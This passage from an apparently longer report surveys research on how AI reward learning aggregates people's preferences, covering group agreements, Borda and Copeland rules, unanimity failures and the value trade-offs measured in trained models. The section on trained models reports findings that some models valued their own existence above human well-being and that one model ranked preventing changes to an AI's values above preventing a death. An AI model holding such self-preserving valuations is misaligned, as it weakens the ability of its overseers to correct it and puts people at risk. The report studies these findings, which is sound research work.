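A single compromise can represent almost nobody, so *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets people form groups, each with its own agreement. Each person starts with a set of value weights that add up to 1, a table that rates each option under each value, and a limit on how far they are willing to move. A program links people whose positions are close enough for both of them. It then moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to and back towards their own original position, and cuts a link if two positions drift too far apart. People who remain connected end up with the same weights.

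A person's loss from an agreed weight ω_j is ((ω_j − ω_ij)/(1 − ω_ij))², where ω_ij is the weight they originally gave value j. The denominator makes the same change in weight produce a larger loss on the values they care about most. It also gives extra influence to people who put most of their weight on one value. If one person's weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another's are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a plain average gives the first value a weight of 0.6, but minimising their total loss gives it about 0.75.

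The number of groups depends on how flexible people are. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues had no data on this, so they gave everyone the same limit and tried several. With the Dutch energy data, this time for 876 people, the strictest limit produced 45 groups, the next two produced 8 and 3, and the loosest produced one. Of the 45 groups, one was large and the others were tiny, often with a single member. With eight groups, the average distance between two members' weights was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. Becoming a major energy supplier was the best of the six policies for one group and the worst for another.

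The strictest limit divided 36 European countries into 11 groups, and the next strictest divided them into 2. One of the two groups is mainly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and the other is mainly Western European countries. The paper reports that the more religious group views divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the more religious countries generally rate both lower in the 2022 data.

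Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report large improvements over the single agreements of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Much of the improvement is automatic, since agreements for smaller groups can always fit their members more closely, and 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also measure success with the same loss that their method minimises. The results show how much disagreement a single agreement hides, but not how many groups a society ought to have.

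### Learning groups and their policies together

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each group. People compare two sequences of actions, both overall and on each value. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns one scoring model per value, which everyone shares, and a weight vector for each group. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall preferences, updates the weights and scoring models, and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that can follow any of the weight vectors, and people compare the new behaviour this policy produces.

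The algorithm adjusts an unrestricted number z for each value and calculates that value's weight as e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all values. The weights therefore stay positive and add up to 1, so every group's rates are consistent throughout training.

The tests used simulated people in two small environments. In one, firefighters balance professional conduct against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination, keeping pedestrians safe and keeping passengers comfortable. The percentages show how many of people's overall comparisons each method reproduced, averaged over ten runs:

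| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different weight vectors among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new algorithm | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| New algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Earlier algorithm that doesn't learn groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Earlier grouping algorithm without new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

In the car environment, about five groups reproduced the preferences of people with 14 different weight vectors fairly well, though two groups with different weights sometimes ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter environment, fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best available, but most were close.

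The simulated people also agreed completely about what each value means, which makes the task easier. If real people disagree about what counts as safe driving, the shared scoring model may treat that as a difference in how much they care about safety. Nobody can tell how important a value is to a group from the group's weights alone, because the weights depend on the scores. For example, doubling the safety scores and halving every group's weight on safety before rescaling would leave all the preferences unchanged.

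### One reward or several?

Only some decisions allow separate policies for different people. Two users can have different writing assistants, but a municipality has one energy policy, and a donated kidney goes to one patient.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). These exchanges swap donors among patients whose own willing donors are not a match. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers first asked members of the public which patient characteristics should matter. They then described eight types of patient, who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and asked people to choose who should receive a kidney. A statistical model turned these choices into a priority weight for each type, which the algorithm used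 to break ties.

In simulations, the weights clearly changed who received a kidney. Some types of patient gained and others lost compared with an algorithm that ignored priorities. But the exact sizes of the weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked patients. This is reassuring when the weights are used only to break ties, because errors in them cannot reduce the number of transplants. The exact weights would matter much more in a weighted sum that could give up one transplant to help a higher-priority patient.

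Where separate policies are possible, they can serve people much better than a shared one. Suppose the choice is between the earlier replies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and two groups have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). With its own policy, each group gets its favourite reply, which is worth 8 to it. A shared reward with the average weights of (0.5, 0.5) gives the first two replies 5 each and the balanced reply 4. A policy that maximises this reward therefore picks one of the first two, which is worth 8 to one group and 2 to the other, and never the balanced reply, which is worth 4 to both.

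Xiong and Singh's method reaches such compromises without averaging anyone's weights. Each group sets a minimum for its own reward, and the system comes as close as it can to meeting every group's minimum at once. Suppose two groups each ask for at least 5, and the system can reach any mix of helpfulness and harmlessness that adds up to 8. It chooses (4, 4), which gives each group a reward of 4. However, a group can gain by exaggerating its minimum. If the first group asks for 8 instead of 5, the system moves to (6.5, 1.5), which gives the first group 5.5 and the second only 2.5.

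Separate policies also work poorly when one group's choices harm someone else. If a group cares little about harmlessness, its assistant may give members dangerous instructions that lead to outsiders being harmed. A shared minimum for harmlessness, with separate weights above it, would limit that harm and still let groups differ on matters that affect only themselves.

The methods also differ in whether they guarantee consistent exchange rates:

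| Method | Consistent rates? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Each objective has one weight |
| Power mean | Yes, at any given set of scores | All the rates are slopes of one function |
| Different discount factors, with Pitis's remedy | Yes, at any given date | Each date has one weight vector |
| Brennan and colleagues' learned policy | It sets no rates | It counts each situation separately |
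| Lera-Leri and colleagues | Not with three or more values | It fits each pair separately |
| Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues | Yes, within a group | Each group has one weight vector |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Yes, within a group | Each group has one weight vector |
| Kidney exchange | Yes | Each type of patient has one weight |

Even the methods that guarantee consistent rates within each group allow the rates to differ between groups. This is harmless while each policy serves only its own group. But if an organisation runs several of these policies on the same budget or forest, one policy may use resources to undo what another has just done, and the swap cycle described at the start becomes possible again.

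## What exchange rates result when a reward is learned from people's choices?

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum of objectives. In the common alternative for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead pick the better of two replies to the same request, and the developers fit a single reward function to the pooled choices. The fitted reward implies how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, even though nobody specified it.

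The usual model is called Bradley–Terry. It gives each reply y a score r(y) and assumes that people choose y over another reply z with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The odds of choosing y over z are then e^r(y)/e^r(z), which is a ratio of two weights, so the odds satisfy the product condition. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Because each reply has a single score, the ranking is consistent even if people's choices were not. When people disagree, the scores are one of several possible compromises, and the choice among them matters.

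### A hidden voting rule

In the ideal case, the compromise is the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the average chance that a person prefers it to a reply drawn from those used for comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks replies by these scores, even when people's preferences depend on information missing from the reward model's input.

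*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reply with a higher observed average chance of winning must have a higher score. When the scores fit the choices best, no small change to any reply's score improves the fit. This happens only when the average chance of winning that the scores predict for each reply equals the average observed in the choices, an equation the paper traces to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Since a reply's predicted average rises with its score, the scores must rank replies in the same order as the observed averages. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give every reply its own score.

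The learned exchange rate depends on which replies people compare. In the earlier example, the full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer scores 1 and 2. Suppose there is also a refusal, which scores 0 and 2. If 60% of people think a point of harmlessness is worth 1 point of helpfulness, they rank the full answer first, then the cautious one, then the refusal. The other 40% think it is worth 10 points, so they rank the cautious answer first, then the refusal, then the full answer.

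| | Refusals are 10% of the sample | Refusals are a third of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score, full answer | 55.5% | **56.7%** |
| Borda score, cautious answer | 50.5% | **63.3%** |
| Borda score, refusal | 23.0% | 30.0% |
| Fitted value of a point of harmlessness, in points of helpfulness | 1.84 | 2.20 |

The other two replies share the rest of the sample equally, and a reply drawn against itself counts as a tie. The cautious answer overtakes the full one once refusals make up more than a fifth of the sample, because everyone prefers the cautious answer to a refusal, while only 60% prefer the full answer to a refusal. People's opinions are the same in every column. If the group had asked for rates directly, the median would be 1 and the geometric mean 2.5, whichever replies were in the sample.

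Paraphrases can have the same effect. A language model may produce ten versions of one refusal and a single cautious answer, and each version counts as a separate option. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance, just as someone had to decide whether pine and oak forest were one quantity or two.

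People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. When refusals make up a third of the sample, the 60% could claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer. The cautious answer's score would then fall to 43.3%, and the full answer would come first.

Borda's defenders like that it tends to pick broadly acceptable replies, and in the example the cautious answer is the only one that nobody ranks last. Critics say this favours bland replies. It can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms poorer students.

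### What the labels contain

The exchange rate can also depend on how many comparisons developers collect for each purpose. A dataset published by the AI company Anthropic has one part in which people chose the more helpful reply and another in which they chose the more harmless one. Suppose a developer pools both kinds of labels for the full and cautious answers, and people judging helpfulness always choose the full answer while people judging harmlessness always choose the cautious one. If a share s of the labels is for helpfulness, the odds that a label favors the full answer are s/(1 − s), so the full answer gets the higher reward whenever helpfulness labels are the majority.

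Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. On the Anthropic data, the range was wide where the two instructions conflicted. Lowering the scores of replies with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

Many developers replace the individual choices with the majority's choice on each pair before they fit the reward. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, the full answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it comes first however many refusals are in the sample. The 40% lose all influence, and a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Because every label for a given pair is now the same, fitting also pushes the scores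 apart without limit. The developers' method of keeping the scores finite then determines the sizes of the differences and the exchange rates they imply.

Majorities can also form a cycle, as Condorcet found, and then no reward can match them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies, where two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The log odds of these preferences add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the log odds implied by any set of scores add up to 0. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

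Describing the replies in more detail doesn't solve the problem, because the problem is in the preferences. Dong and colleagues show that it can even increase the error. If a reward model represents two replies identically, it also can't represent a cycle that runs through both. More detail therefore removes the error that comes from treating different replies as the same, but exposes the error that comes from cycles. In their tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

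A developer can avoid the problem by giving up the single reward. A maximal lottery chooses replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply or mixture of replies would beat it on average. For the cycle, it gives each reply a chance of one third. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare under the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. But it contains no exchange rates, so it can't be used where one is needed, such as in setting a tax or publishing a weight.

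### Overruling everyone

If every reply can have its own score, the fitted reward respects unanimity, because a reply that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. But real reward models have to score replies that nobody has compared, so they calculate the score from a reply's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can rank a reply above one that everyone prefers to it, even with complete rankings from every person.

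Unanimity is rare among many people, but it is more likely among a few principles. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, therefore treat each principle in a written set as a voter. The following invented case adapts their construction. Two thirds of the labels on each pair come from judging helpfulness alone, and one third from judging harmlessness alone:

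| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 5 | −0.428 |
| X | 0.1 | 5.1 | −0.432 |
| Y | 9 | 3 | 0.127 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0.426 |

X is better than W on both principles but gets a lower reward because of the other comparisons. Two thirds of the labels favour Y over W, and two thirds favour Z over Y, although Y is 9 points more helpful than W and Z is only 1 point more helpful than Y. A large weight on helpfulness would predict a much bigger majority for Y over W than for Z over Y. In the best fit, most of Z's advantage over Y comes from its lower harmlessness, and the weights are 0.043 for helpfulness and −0.086 for harmlessness.

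A reward with a negative weight on harmlessness has no sensible exchange rate between the two principles. It also fails the test given earlier, under which a group's weights satisfy unanimity only if they are a mix of the members' weights with no negative shares. The members' weights here are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no such mix can contain a negative number. Averaging the members' stated weights would have avoided the problem.

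More flexible reward functions can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with limits on their parameters. For weighted sums, they can restore unanimity by controlling the data. Under some further assumptions, it is enough that the compared replies differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. This condition is idealised, and even when it holds, the reward can contradict a consistent set of majority verdicts.

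Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. Their method fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the reply that beats the most others by majority, among those that a weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous judgment. The method assumes that each person's own ranking comes from a weighted sum. Ge and colleagues prove that a rule limited to weighted sums cannot always respect unanimous judgments if it uses only majority verdicts, so their method also requires data on which judgments are unanimous.

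In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop the assumption about people's rankings. They add a correction to each reply's weighted sum and use a linear program to find the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous judgment and as many majority judgments as possible. New replies have no corrections, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum itself for each comparison it gets wrong. On real data with labels from individual annotators, that version's weighted sum violated only 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority judgments than the Bradley–Terry fit. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect weight vector in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

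### Do choices show how strongly people care?

In the example with refusals, the 40% would have made the same choices if they valued a point of harmlessness at 100 points of helpfulness instead of 10. The geometric mean of stated rates would have risen from 2.5 to 6.3, but the learned reward would not have changed. More varied replies could distinguish a rate of 10 from a rate of 100, for instance if people chose between two replies, one slightly more harmless but 50 points less helpful than the other. The survey in Ghana and Kenya varied the number of cash transfers for this reason. With enough such questions, a person's exchange rates can be inferred from their choices.

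We cannot tell from people's choices how much one person cares compared with another unless we assume something about the noise in their answers. Halpern and colleagues show that, under the usual models, two populations can produce identical choice frequencies for a pair of replies and still differ in average utility. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split may mean that nobody cares or that two opposing camps care a great deal. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases if people's preferences follow a suitable model. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they care.

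Aouad and colleagues show that the standard fit gives too little influence to people with strong preferences. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an option gives 70% of people 1 unit of utility and costs the other 30% 10 units. The average utility is −2.3, so the option does more harm than good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins 51% of all choices and gets a higher reward than doing nothing. When differences between replies follow a normal distribution, each person's weights count in proportion to how variable their choices are, so someone who always makes the same choice has almost no influence.

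Their sign estimator selects the reward that agrees with the most individual choices, ignoring how large the score differences are. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If the reward is also a weighted sum and the comparisons are varied enough, it recovers the ratios between the average weights too, and so the exchange rates. But it does not fix the 30% example, where opinions are lopsided and most choices still favor the harmful option.

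The test used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people, each based on a real person's survey responses, so the true average was known. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons that the reward got wrong fell from about 13% to under 8%. An angle of 41° is still large. With only two features, it could turn a true exchange rate of 1 into 14. The reward in the test had 2,880 features, and its rankings were much more accurate than the angle suggests, but accurate rankings do not show that any particular exchange rate is right.

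### The rates that trained models display

A trained language model may not follow the exchange rates in its reward, so researchers have measured the models' own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses normally distributed noise. If outcome x has average utility μ_x and variance σ_x², the probability of choosing x over y is

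Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The larger models' preferences were surprisingly consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. They found that models valued people's lives unequally depending on their country, and that some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

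Their robustness checks covered translation into seven languages, different phrasing and labels, and unrelated text before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They asked five models to make the same choices with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. There were 50 outcomes, and the models could reason before answering. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one fitted utility by the other and compared the largest ratio across the five tasks with the smallest:

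| Model | Median change in the ratio | Change exceeded by 5% of pairs | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69× | 29× | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15× | 10× | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33× | 46× | 70% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49× | 156× | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68× | 76× | 70% |

The average of the medians is 2.47. For money against human life, the typical change was 1.89×. The broad order of outcomes was nearly the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so saving lives stayed above receiving money and money above debt. The changes were largest within categories such as human life and animal welfare. In six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay, but it did so in no region when no task was stated.

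The largest changes in the table probably overstate the instability. Trhlik and colleagues give "no change" a utility of 0, and a ratio becomes very sensitive when the utility in its denominator is close to 0. If that utility falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio grows tenfold even though the model's choices have barely changed. Another problem is that a ratio of utilities is an exchange rate in this report's sense only if utility is proportional to the amount. If a model's utility for saving 100 lives is only twice its utility for saving one, the ratio between two outcomes is a poor guide to how many units of one would equal the other.

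The median change is harder to dismiss, although surveys of people can vary almost as much. Two methods used with the same respondents in Ghana and Kenya gave values for a young child's life, relative to income, that differed by a factor of 2.2. A model's answers may change because it has no fixed rate, or because it adapts them to what a Reddit reader or a teacher is likely to want. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Either way, a rate measured without a stated task is a poor guide to the rate a model will apply when writing a news article.

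Minor changes of wording seem to matter less, although the evidence is mixed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, a separate experiment had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries. Changing the task altered its choices significantly in 37% of tests, and paraphrasing did so in 10%. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured models' values with five versions of each prompt. Scores varied by 2.5% when models made decisions in scenarios and by 9.3% when they filled in a questionnaire about their values. Neither study tested paraphrases on exchange rates. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) comes closer, because it asked models how much money a person should accept for an extra hour's wait. Most of the models gave a higher figure if the appointment was medical, which is reasonable. Nearly all of them also changed their answer when the prompt mentioned the person's gender, often by a similar amount for men and women, which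 is hard to justify.

### Learned rates against stated rates

Stated weights are much easier to inspect than a learned reward. If a developer publishes weights of 0.6 and 0.4, along with the scales of the two scores, anyone can work out the exchange rate and its effect on a given pair of replies. A learned reward spreads the same information over many parameters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, and lists the auditing of learned rules among the field's unsolved problems. But published weights can give false reassurance, because the real rate also depends on the models that produce the scores.

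Generalisation is a stronger argument for learned rewards than for stated rates. Halpern and colleagues note that people are better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it, and that a list of objectives will always leave something out. A person who cannot say what a point of harmlessness is worth can still say which of two replies is better, and a reward learned from such choices can pick up considerations that nobody thought to list. But the reward extends these considerations to new replies by fitting features, and the failures of unanimity arise in that step. A stated rate between two harms applies to any amount of either, as long as the rate is constant, but does not cover a harm that is not on the list.

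Someone who thinks a published rate is wrong can propose another, and officials can calculate what the change would do. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example have no number to object to and may never learn that the chatbot left something out. Learned rewards do have an advantage in collecting opinions, because anyone can contribute comparisons, including the many people who refuse to put a price on a life. But contributing comparisons is a weak form of appeal, because nobody can tell in advance whether a few hundred new ones will change the reward a little, a lot or in the wrong direction.

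A developer can keep the learned reward and still publish the rates it implies. To find a rate, the developer can take a reply, reduce its harmlessness by a known amount, and measure how much extra helpfulness restores the original reward. Repeating this for many requests would give a range of rates, which people could compare with the rates they would have stated. Developers would also need to run the same test on the finished model in the tasks it performs, since its choices can differ from those with the highest reward.
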